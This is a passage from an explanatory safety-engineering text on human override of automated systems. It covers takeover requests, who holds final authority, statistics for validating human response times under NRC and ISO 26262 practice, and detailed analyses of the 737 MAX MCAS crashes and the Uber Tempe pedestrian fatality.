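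The same problem arises in cars with automated lane keeping when a driver ignores a takeover request. After at least 10 seconds, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops, which UN Regulation 157 calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. A stationary car on a motorway is still dangerous. A driver approaching at 130 kilometres per hour who reacts after 2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 165 metres to stop. Beyond a bend or in fog, that driver may not see the car soon enough. Stopping on the hard shoulder is much safer if the car can reach it.

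An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight, but if the pilot of a suitably equipped light aircraft stops responding, the automation can fly to an airport and land. This takes far more sensing and computing than stopping a mower, and more equipment has to keep working once the pilot no longer responds.

### Who has the last word

All these safeguards act because a person is doing nothing. The choice is harder when a person is doing something that the automation calculates will cause a crash. Some people would leave final authority with the person, because designers cannot foresee every situation and the person may know something that the sensors cannot detect. Others would let the automation overrule someone who is about to cause a disaster.

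*Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009) proposes a compromise in which the person stays in charge until the risk becomes "grave", and the automation then takes over only to restore a safe state. The automation should warn the person first if there is time, and intervene at the last moment when it can still succeed.

It is hard to choose when the automation should brake. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needed 64 metres to stop. If the automation brakes at that distance, it will sometimes overrule a driver who was about to swerve safely. If it waits until the obstacle is 50 metres away and the driver does nothing, the car will hit the obstacle at 14 metres per second. Waiting longer leaves the decision to the driver more often but makes the remaining collisions worse.

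On the road, the evidence favours automatic intervention. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police reports for cars with and without crash-avoidance systems. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27 percent less often, and cars that also braked automatically 50 percent less often. Buyers who chose optional systems may have been more careful drivers, but that would not easily explain why braking helped so much more than a warning. Drivers can usually cancel the automatic braking by steering or pressing the accelerator.

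The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots since 2014, including one who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. There is no comparison group for that count, but an unconscious pilot diving towards the ground has little chance of surviving without the system. Pilots can override it, and its designers tried to make it act so late that it would rarely interfere with deliberate low flying.

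Flight-envelope protection, which keeps an airliner within safe limits of speed and attitude, has a more mixed record. In 2008 the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pushed its nose down after receiving false data about the angle of the airflow. The crew needed more authority over the automation, because the captain pulled back on the stick and at first nothing happened. More than 100 people were injured, but the crew landed the aircraft safely. Air France flight 447 shows the danger of losing the protection. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of another A330, the autopilot disconnected, and the protection against stalling stopped working. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

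These accidents cannot show whether pilots or automatic protections save more lives overall. Investigators examine crashes closely, but a pilot who corrects a fault or a protection that prevents a stall may leave little trace. The cases do suggest asking how often an automatic override's sensors will be wrong, and how much harm the override will do when they are.

Under ONR's rule for reactors, operators may start a safety system early, and may step in if it fails, but must not be able to cancel one that is responding correctly to a real demand. The rule suits reactors because an unnecessary shutdown usually does little harm beyond the loss of money. A false automatic command that puts an aircraft into a dive can injure or kill people, so a designer has much stronger reasons to let the pilot cancel it.

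### The cliff-edge principle

Designers can also reduce such conflicts by not having a person and the automation share a task. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue that one or the other should control it. They want designers to hold automation back until it can take over completely and with perfect reliability, then switch in one step. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle, in contrast to the usual gradual shift from manual to automatic control.

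Until full automation is ready, Young and Stanton would use an automated system's sensors to help people do the work themselves, mainly because of the out-of-the-loop problem. For example, a car could display the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead instead of controlling its own speed.

They make an exception for small parts of a task that need little conscious thought or exceed human ability, such as stability control in a car. Emergency braking arguably belongs here too, since the driver keeps driving until the last moment. The crash figures above are therefore evidence for a narrow automatic safeguard, not for systems that steer for half an hour while the driver watches.

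The strongest objection is that delaying automated vehicles leads to more deaths. Young and Stanton cite models in which automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such figures may not account for the problems automation causes for the people who supervise it. This criticism is fair for partly automated cars but weaker for vehicles with no driver to distract.

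Perfect reliability is also impossible, and engineers usually learn how a system fails by running it under supervision. Young and Stanton thought that automation would probably need several decades before it could drive without a human fallback. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in limited areas of several cities, with remote staff to help when a vehicle gets stuck. Their developers did not offer customers partial automation, much as the principle recommends, but they first spent years testing with safety drivers, who had to do the monitoring that the principle is meant to eliminate.

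## Testing with real people and keeping the result valid

If a design still relies on a person, someone has to test whether real people can do what the calculations assume. A test can easily make people look faster than they will be in an emergency. The NRC guide on manual actions during fires explains in detail how to prevent this, and most of its instructions apply to any credited action.

### Running a demonstration

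Each of these conditions keeps a particular delay in the result.

1. Pick a crew at random from those that already work together. A hand-picked crew, or one fresh from training on this action, will probably be faster than the crew on duty when the fault occurs.
2. Use the smallest crew that the rules allow on any shift, and leave out anyone who would have another job in the emergency, such as firefighting. Extra people can share work that one person would have to do in sequence.
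3. Start people where they normally are. A worker in a remote part of the plant may have to finish a task before leaving, and a colleague may have to go and fetch someone who is out of contact. If everyone is waiting in the control room, the test misses these delays.
4. Leave tools, keys and protective clothing in their usual places. If a valve tends to be stiff, don't free it before the test.
5. Introduce the fault at the moment that leaves the least time, and give the control room the other work it would have then. An idle supervisor answers the radio sooner than one who is directing three teams.
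6. Show the crew only the signals that the real fault would produce, and let them find the procedure themselves. If someone tells them which valve to close, the test skips the diagnosis.
7. Time every stage, from the cue until the crew has confirmed that the action worked. Starting the clock when the worker sets off can leave out most of the response.

The NRC also wants crews to work with the expected lighting, noise and protective equipment, as far as is safe. If a worker can't turn a valve while the reactor is running, the plant can measure that step during a shutdown or collect several independent estimates. The assessor then adds the extra margin for whatever the test could not reproduce. If smoke could seriously reduce visibility, the NRC generally gives the action no credit.

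One demonstration can cover several actions if they are alike in timing, location and surroundings. The plant should then test the hardest of them, since success with an easy one is weak evidence that people can do the others.

### Choosing where to test

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | Whether the route, labels, tools and written steps work | How long people take to notice and diagnose a fault they do not expect |
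| Simulator | How many crews respond to the same dangerous fault | Physical effort, real fear, or any fault that the simulator cannot reproduce |
| Test track | How surprised drivers steer and brake a real car | Ordinary traffic, or habits formed over months of use |
| Live drill | How people, radios, doors and equipment work together on a normal shift | Faults too dangerous to create, or how most other crews would do |

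Assessors often time the diagnosis in a simulator and the physical work in a walk-through, then add the results. This can leave out the handover, in which control room staff have to reach a worker, explain the task and hear it repeated back. A live drill includes the handover, so even one is a useful check on the total time.

### Validating the whole system

Nuclear plants combine these methods in integrated system validation. NUREG-0711, the NRC's model for reviewing human-factors work, defines it as a performance-based test of whether the equipment, software and people together meet their requirements. Five experts ranked integrated system validation first among 11 topics by importance to regulatory review and urgency of new guidance, according to a workshop paper published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021).

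NRC's *Integrated System Validation* bases its method on four kinds of validity. The system under test must resemble the real one, the measurements must capture the performance that matters, the test design must not distort the result, and there must be enough data to support the conclusion. A simulator that produces one alarm when the real fault would set off five fails the first requirement. The same weakness also affected the assumptions about how pilots would respond in the Boeing 737 MAX.

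Digital controls made such validation more urgent, because one software fault can disable several automatic protections at once and leave the operators as the backup. NRC's *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014) announced staff guidance on when a plant may count on them. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016) extends that guidance to other important manual actions and divides the work into four phases:

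- **Analysis.** The applicant calculates the time available, estimates the time required and justifies a margin. One acceptable margin is the longest time that operators would need to recover from any single credible error.
- **Preliminary validation.** People who did not do the analysis check it. If the margin is under 30 minutes, they use at least two methods, such as a walk-through and a partial simulator.
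- **Integrated system validation.** Every crew at an existing plant responds in real time in a simulator that reproduces its control room. Workers elsewhere use the actual equipment or an accurate mock-up.
- **Long-term monitoring.** The plant checks that operators can still perform the action as equipment, procedures and training change.

The third phase has two criteria for time. The crews' average must be no longer than the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. Suppose the estimate is 12 minutes, the margin is 6 and the time available is 20. Five crews take 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 minutes. Their average of 11.4 minutes meets the first criterion, but the slowest crew's time plus the margin is 21 minutes, so the action fails the second. The plant must then change the design or consider automating the action.

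Preliminary validation reduces the risk of discovering this after the control room is built. Idaho National Laboratory also recommends evaluating designs early instead of relying on a final test. In its 2008 comments on an industry proposal, the NRC asked why validation should wait until after a licence was approved. Under the same proposal, opening two valves and starting a pump would have counted as a single one-minute step if all three controls were on one touchscreen. Timing operators at that screen would show whether one minute is enough.

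Testing every crew removes the risk of picking a fast one, but one success from each of six crews is too small a sample to show that crews will succeed reliably.

### When all of 20 drivers must cope

Carmakers face the same problem with far more users. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It rates a possible failure by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how controllable it is, meaning how likely the driver is to react in time to avoid the harm. The part that covers this rating, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is due for revision.

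Controllability has four classes. C0 means controllable in general. In C1, at least 99 percent of drivers can usually avoid the harm, in C2 at least 90 percent can, and in C3 fewer than 90 percent can. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that these definitions assume an attentive driver, a doubtful assumption once the car has been steering itself for half an hour.

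To support a C2 rating, manufacturers commonly put 20 ordinary drivers through the failure, and all 20 must cope. If each driver independently has a probability *p* of failing, the probability that *n* drivers all succeed is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would give a perfect result only 5 percent of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

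For 20 drivers, *p* is 0.139, so a perfect score is compatible with almost 14 percent of drivers failing. For larger numbers of trials, *p* is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The usual test therefore shows that about 86 percent of drivers can cope, although C2 is meant for at least 90 percent. It would take 29 drivers to show 90 percent and 299 to show the 99 percent for C1. If one driver fails, those numbers rise to 46 and 473.

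A small test can also reject a good design. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, at least one of 20 drivers will fail in about 18 percent of tests. The manufacturer may want to dismiss that driver as an exception and repeat the test, but repeating it until every driver succeeds also makes a worse design more likely to pass. If the true failure rate is 5 percent, the chance that all 20 drivers succeed is 36 percent in a single test, but the chance that this happens at least once in three tests is 74 percent.

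In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich applied the 20-driver rule on a German test track. Twenty people used Tesla's Autopilot and 19 drove the same model by hand, all following another car at up to 60 km/h. After about 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing a stationary target. Three of the Autopilot drivers hit it, but none of the manual drivers did.

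The test also required the group's average shortest time to collision to exceed one second. The Autopilot group passed with 1.26 seconds, although about half of them came within one second of hitting the target. The manual drivers averaged 3.79 seconds. With so few people, the difference in collisions was not statistically significant, but the difference in time to collision was. The 20-driver rule detected a serious problem here, but it would be much less likely to detect a problem that affected only one driver in fifty.

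### When 299 trials are impractical

Few organisations can run a surprise test on 299 people, and rarer events require much larger tests. In an example from the University of York, showing with 95 percent confidence that automated cars travel an average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions takes 11.6 million test kilometres without a collision. The count starts again whenever the software changes.

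Engineers can learn more from each trial by measuring times instead of only counting passes. Suppose 20 people's times follow a lognormal curve with a measured σ of 0.3. If the time available is about 2.7 times their median, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of people would be late. The earlier calculation required only twice the median because it treated the median and σ as exactly known. This method needs far fewer than 299 people, but it assumes that the slowest times also fit the curve, and a group of 20 includes very few of those. It also leaves out people who never act.

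Testers can also make the test harder than the real task, for instance by giving people half the usual warning time. If everyone still succeeds, the result gives some reassurance about untested conditions, though it doesn't provide a precise failure rate.

Experts can also take the place of ordinary users. *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (2015) describes a method in which skilled motorcyclists rate how controllable a failure is, with three hazardous events as examples. This makes sense when a failure could throw an ordinary rider off the motorcycle. However, an expert who handles the failure easily has to guess how a novice would do.

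The safest choice is often to count on the person for less of the risk reduction and get the rest from an independent automatic safeguard. Twenty-nine successes in a row support a failure rate below 10 percent, which is enough for the credit that Bridges allows for an operator's response to an alarm.

### Faults that spoil a test

Most common faults make people look better than they are.

| Fault | Effect on the result |
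|---|---|
| Participants know that something will happen | Times too short |
| Volunteers are younger or fitter than the users | Times usually too short |
| The report gives an average and omits the slowest cases | Failures hidden |
| The same people do many trials | Times too short, and the sample looks larger than it is |
| The analyst discards people who did not finish | Failure rate may be too low |
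| The simulator feels or behaves differently from the real system | Times too short or too long |

To avoid forewarning participants, Wiggerich told them they were assessing the car's use and comfort, and hid the target in a tent until the last lap. A cover story like this works only once per person.

Recent driving studies show how easily a sample can differ from the public. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, partly recruited through campus mailing lists. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tested 24 people of similar background and excluded anyone who needed glasses to drive. It acknowledges that the uniform sample limits how far its results apply. Such samples may be good enough to compare two displays, but they are a poor basis for claiming that nearly everyone can cope. Age had no consistent effect on average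 takeover times in the large analysis described earlier, so a young sample does not always distort the average. A young sample matters more when the action takes strength or good eyesight.

Repeated trials can make a small sample look large. *Revisiting Interactions of Multiple Driver States in Heterogenous Population and Cognitive Tasks* (2024) collected 882 drives from 42 people, who drove 21 times each. If a pass-or-fail test of that size had no failures, treating every drive as independent would put the highest plausible failure rate at 0.3 percent. Counting people instead would put it at 6.9 percent. The second figure is safer when some people can do the task every time and others never can.

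In a test of an override, the assessor should find out why each person dropped out and count the dropout as a failure unless the cause was unrelated, because someone who can't complete the task may be the person the test is meant to find. Studies of attention normally leave such people out. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), for example, six of the 40 people recruited could not complete the tasks, and the analysis used the other 34.

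### After the system enters service

A successful test applies only to the people, equipment and procedures in place that day. The NRC wants plants to repeat demonstrations of complex actions, such as those that involve ambiguous signals, delicate adjustments or coordination between several places. Regular training is enough for simpler actions. Its guide lets crews take turns, since it may be impractical for every crew to demonstrate an action each year. In a plant with five crews and one demonstration a year, the last crew would wait five years.

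Drills can show that an action is taking longer before anyone misses a deadline. Suppose people have 30 minutes for an action, and yearly drills take 12, 13.5 and then 15.5 minutes. All three crews finish in time, but the third no longer meets a factor-of-two margin. The plant should find out whether the cause is a slower crew, an extra step in the procedure or a valve that has become harder to turn.

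Drills should also measure how much manual skill has faded. If an instructor explains the task again just before the drill, the result shows how well people perform after a reminder they will not get in an emergency. The first attempt after months without practice is more informative, so the plant should record it before any coaching.

Some changes require an immediate retest. A software update may alter when an alarm sounds or what a button does, and a smaller night shift may leave nobody free to walk to the valve. The retest can be limited to the parts of the response that the change affects, provided someone has checked which parts those are. The NRC does not expect plants to repeat the full validation periodically, but it does expect them to protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes and to teach designers which equipment the operators depend on.

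Records of real overrides provide evidence that tests cannot. Each entry should include when the cue appeared, when the person acted, and whether the override took effect. The log should also include presses that did nothing, overrides that came too late, and cases in which someone should have acted but did not. The control doesn't record those last cases, so someone has to look for them in incident reports and system data. Even a clean record may prove little, since three successful overrides in two years are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent.

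### What a reviewer should ask to see

Before accepting that a person will prevent the harm, a reviewer should ask for:

- the basis for the cue and the deadline, and evidence that the action prevents the harm if someone completes it in time;
- the full sequence of steps, using only alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the fault;
- how the tester chose the participants, what they knew beforehand and how they differ from the real users;
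- every participant's time for each stage, including failures, dropouts and earlier tests of the same design;
- what the test left out, and how much time the assessor added for it;
- the number of different people tested, and the highest failure rate still compatible with the result;
- confirmation by someone who did not do the original analysis;
- changes since the test to software, equipment, procedures or staffing, with the results of any retests;
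- recent drill times and the log of real overrides, including failed and missed ones;
- what happens if nobody acts.

A new system has no service record, so some of these items may not exist. The reviewer can then accept the claim for a limited period or number of users and set a date for checking the first records. If the applicant can offer only an average response time and a statement that staff have had training, the reviewer should reject the claim until better evidence arrives.

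## Two accidents examined with both questions

An assessor can also fill in the record after an accident, using data from flight and vehicle recorders instead of timed trials. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots could reach every control, but one control was probably too heavy to move, and false warnings made it hard to choose the right control. When an Uber test car crashed in Tempe, Arizona, the controls worked, but the operator was looking at her phone.

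### MCAS and its override

Pilots raise or lower an airliner's nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged surfaces on the tail called elevators. To avoid pulling or pushing for long, they trim the aircraft by tilting the whole horizontal tail surface, called the stabiliser. On the 737 they can do this with electric switches on the control wheel, or by hand with a trim wheel beside each seat that moves the stabiliser through cables.

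The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing therefore added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes MCAS's logic in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, when a sensor measured too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse it with their trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds after they released the switches.

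Two cutout switches between the pilots disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This stops MCAS but also disables the pilots' electric trim, leaving only the hand wheel. A crew that uses the switches before restoring the trim loses the easiest way to undo what MCAS did.

### Three crews with the same kind of fault

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one angle sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. They later extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. When they raised the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. The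 crew did not fully counter the last few activations, and all 189 people on board died.

This crew had roughly eight minutes from the first activation, and flipping the cutout switches takes a second or two. But they did not know what was wrong, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), calls the system "undisclosed" and identifies the faulty sensor as its only source of data.

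A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. Their captain switched off the motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched the motor off again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight, helped by a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. KNKT found that the crew did not fully report the defect and that nobody repaired it before the next flight.

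The FAA then issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to recognise the fault, and to set the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there. On 10 March 2019, the sensor on the captain's side of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The times below come mainly from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The stabiliser was at 4.6 units before MCAS moved it, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

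| Seconds after MCAS first activated | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS runs for 9 seconds and moves the stabiliser to 2.1 units |
| 14 | The captain trims up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 22 | MCAS activates again |
| 28 | The captain trims up for 9 seconds, which brings the stabiliser back to 2.3 |
| 38 | The crew uses the cutout switches |
| 43 | MCAS activates a third time, but the stabiliser does not move |
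| 81 | The overspeed warning sounds |
| About 110 | The first officer tries the hand wheel and says it is not working |
| 191 | The crew has turned the motor back on |
| 201 | MCAS runs for 5 seconds and moves the stabiliser to 1.0 |
| 224 | The recording ends |

All 157 people on board died. One of the three crews landed safely, but three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### How hard the wheel was to turn

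The exact force needed to turn the trim wheel is unknown, because the flight recorder measured the pull on the control columns but not on the wheel. Air loads on the stabiliser grow roughly with the square of airspeed. The first officer's instruments, which were working correctly, showed 267 knots when MCAS first activated, 332 at the cutout, and 360 to 375 after the overspeed warning. The load at 370 knots is about 1.9 times the load at 267. The speed kept rising because the engines stayed near take-off power.

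Pulling back on the column also made the wheel harder to turn, because the raised elevators put a load on the stabiliser that opposed the movement the crew needed. Older 737 manuals described a workaround in which pilots briefly ease the column forward, turn the wheel, and pull back again. An aircraft loses height during this manoeuvre, and this one was only about 450 metres above the airfield when the crew used the cutout switches.

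The crew also needed both pilots on the control columns to hold the nose up. They pulled with 360 to 490 newtons, which is above the certification limit even for a brief two-handed pull. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reports that the nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. The captain therefore could not hold the nose up alone while the first officer turned the wheel. The wheel was within reach, but the answer to the control question was no, at least at that speed and with the stabiliser so far out of trim.

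### The response Boeing assumed

For its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, immediately trim away the extra force, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which determined how reliable the system had to be.

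The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* states that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic. The Ethiopian captain first used electric trim 14 seconds after MCAS activated, and the crew reached for the cutout switches after 38 seconds. Even 38 seconds is too short a figure for T2, because the action also included restoring the trim, which the crew never completed.

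Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, but they didn't experience the other effects of a failed sensor. On the real flights, these included a shaking column and alerts that the instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The Ethiopian crew also heard ground-proximity warnings, and later got a warning that they were flying too fast while the column was still shaking to warn that they were flying too slowly.

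Each alert could call for a different checklist, and the crew that landed safely worked through three. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Startle and the number of alarms probably slowed the pilots' response, but the recorders cannot show how many seconds each added.

### What changed after the accidents

Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree and no more than once in response to a false reading, and limited its movement of the stabiliser to what pilots can counteract by pulling the column. In November 2020 the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again with the new software, an alert for disagreeing sensors, revised checklists and simulator training. Pilots learn from the revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser that flying more slowly makes the wheel easier to turn and that both of them may turn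 it together. Europe's aviation regulator, which followed in January 2021, also lets crews stop a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker.

These changes apply to one type of aircraft. In September 2019 the NTSB had made seven broader recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers of all large airliners to account for every alert a failure could set off when assuming that pilots will respond correctly. It also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions and for displays that show crews which action to take first.

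In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that told the FAA to require realistic pilot response times in safety assessments of significant design changes. The same law required newly certified airliners to have modern crew-alerting systems, but in 2022 Congress exempted the remaining MAX versions on condition that Boeing add other safeguards. The FAA revised its general rule on system safety in August 2024, mainly to deal with hidden failures that become dangerous when combined with other failures. A manufacturer still has to determine a realistic response time by timing ordinary crews while all the alerts are sounding.

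### Who was responsible for the MAX crashes

The two national investigations and the American board gave different weight to the people involved. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors and did not single out one cause (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Euronews (2019) groups them under design, training and maintenance. The Ethiopian report named MCAS as the probable cause and called its activation unrecoverable (quoted in AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*).

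The NTSB (2022) agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures available at the time. It published its comments itself because the Ethiopian report had left them out. The NTSB (2023) repeated that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The argument against the crew is that they left the power high and used the cutout switches before restoring the trim, even though the FAA's directive noted that pilots could use electric trim first.

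This shows that recovery was possible, but the safety assessment depended on an ordinary crew being likely to recover. Boeing and the FAA also had more time and information than either crew. The House committee blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions and for withholding information, and the FAA for weak oversight.

### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching at about 72 km/h with one operator on board. The table uses data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

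| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving itself | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
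| 1.5 | Plans to steer round an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking, without an alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches to manual control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at about 63 km/h | Steering |
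| 0.7 after impact | Under manual control | Brakes |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified it, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators encountered such pedestrians regularly, and their training included motorised dummies that moved into the road.

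Uber had also restricted what the car could do by itself. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the software waited one second whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. If the collision was still unavoidable within that limit, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking too, because of possible radar interference and conflicting brake commands.

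A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when it predicted the collision. By the same calculation, if it had immediately braked at its limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63, with a fifth of the energy. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with Volvo's own systems switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

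### What the operator had time to do

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site. These figures are close to the time before impact minus the full stopping time of 2.1 seconds, so they underestimate the time available, for the reason given earlier. The car left the curve 74 metres from the crash site, travelling at 20 metres per second. It needed 22 metres to stop, so the driver had 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, in which to start braking. Counted from the first detection, the driver had about 4.2 seconds.

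An operator with a foot over the brake, as Uber's rules required, would probably have stopped in time. But 2.6 seconds is slightly less than the average takeover time in the large analysis of driving studies, so it is doubtful that nearly every operator would have stopped in time, and nobody had shown that operators could do so reliably.

By the same calculation, the last useful moment to brake came about 1.1 seconds before impact. The operator looked up just after that, and the alert sounded almost a second too late. The alert was late largely because the car was designed to sound it only if its own permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision.

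Records show that a television programme was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip. She looked at the lower part of the console, where the phone was, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She knew that Uber prohibited phone use.

Her job would have been difficult even without the distraction of her phone. She had to watch the road and the automation, hold her hands and foot over the controls, and record unusual events on a tablet. She had completed the same loop 73 times in automated mode. Until a few months before the crash, a second employee had recorded the events, and could also have noticed a hazard or seen that the operator was watching television. Uber moved to one operator so that it could run more cars. Given the evidence on vigilance, an assessor should have expected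 even operators who followed the rules to lose attention at times.

Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, switched Volvo's systems back on and let its own software brake to soften a collision. It also installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds.

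### Who absorbs the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A probable cause is not a finding of legal liability, but the criminal case also focused on the operator. A prosecutor decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

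*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) described this pattern before the operator knew whether she would face charges. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish notes that Tempe's police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault, while not ruling out charges against the operator.

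Elish gives the Three Mile Island accident as an older example. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct display of a critical water level. In aviation, US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when software does most of the flying. Elish argues that designers have spread control among many people and machines without spreading responsibility in the same way.

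One reply is that the Tempe operator had more control than this account implies. The brake worked, the road was lit well enough, and an attentive person would probably have stopped. If nobody could blame operators for watching television, a company would also find it harder to make them watch the road. Another is that blame does not always fall on the person closest to the accident. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge over the MAX, and a jury acquitted the one former employee who stood trial.

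Elish accepts that the pattern has exceptions. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on its software and manufacturer. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months looking for the cause. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form in the first days after a highly publicised accident.

The operator's guilt is compatible with Elish's argument. The operator was at fault for watching the programme, but the arrangement might still have been unsafe with a more conscientious person in the seat. A company that relies on a human backup should have to show that ordinary operators can do the job for a whole shift, because otherwise the backup mainly provides someone to blame.

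### Checks that would have exposed the problems

The record below uses only what the companies knew or could have found out before the accidents.

| Entry | 737 MAX | Uber test car |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | MCAS lowers the nose because of a false reading | The car fails to avoid a pedestrian away from a crosswalk |
| Cue (T0) | Trim wheel turns and column gets heavier, amid other alerts | The pedestrian comes into view |
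| Person | An ordinary airline crew that has never heard of MCAS | One operator on a familiar loop |
| Control | Trim switches, cutout switches and hand wheel | Steering wheel and brake |
| Deadline (T3) | Before the wheel becomes too heavy, at a time nobody has established | About 1.1 seconds before impact at 72 km/h |
| Evidence | Simulator runs without the other alerts | Closed-course training and occasional camera checks |

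For the MAX, the most revealing check would have been to feed a false sensor reading into a full simulator and time several ordinary crews from the first alert until they restored the trim. Tracing the shared parts would have shown that one sensor could both trigger MCAS and set off the false stall warning. A separate test of the hand wheel, at high speed and with the stabiliser well out of trim, would have shown whether crews could still trim the aircraft by hand after the cutout.

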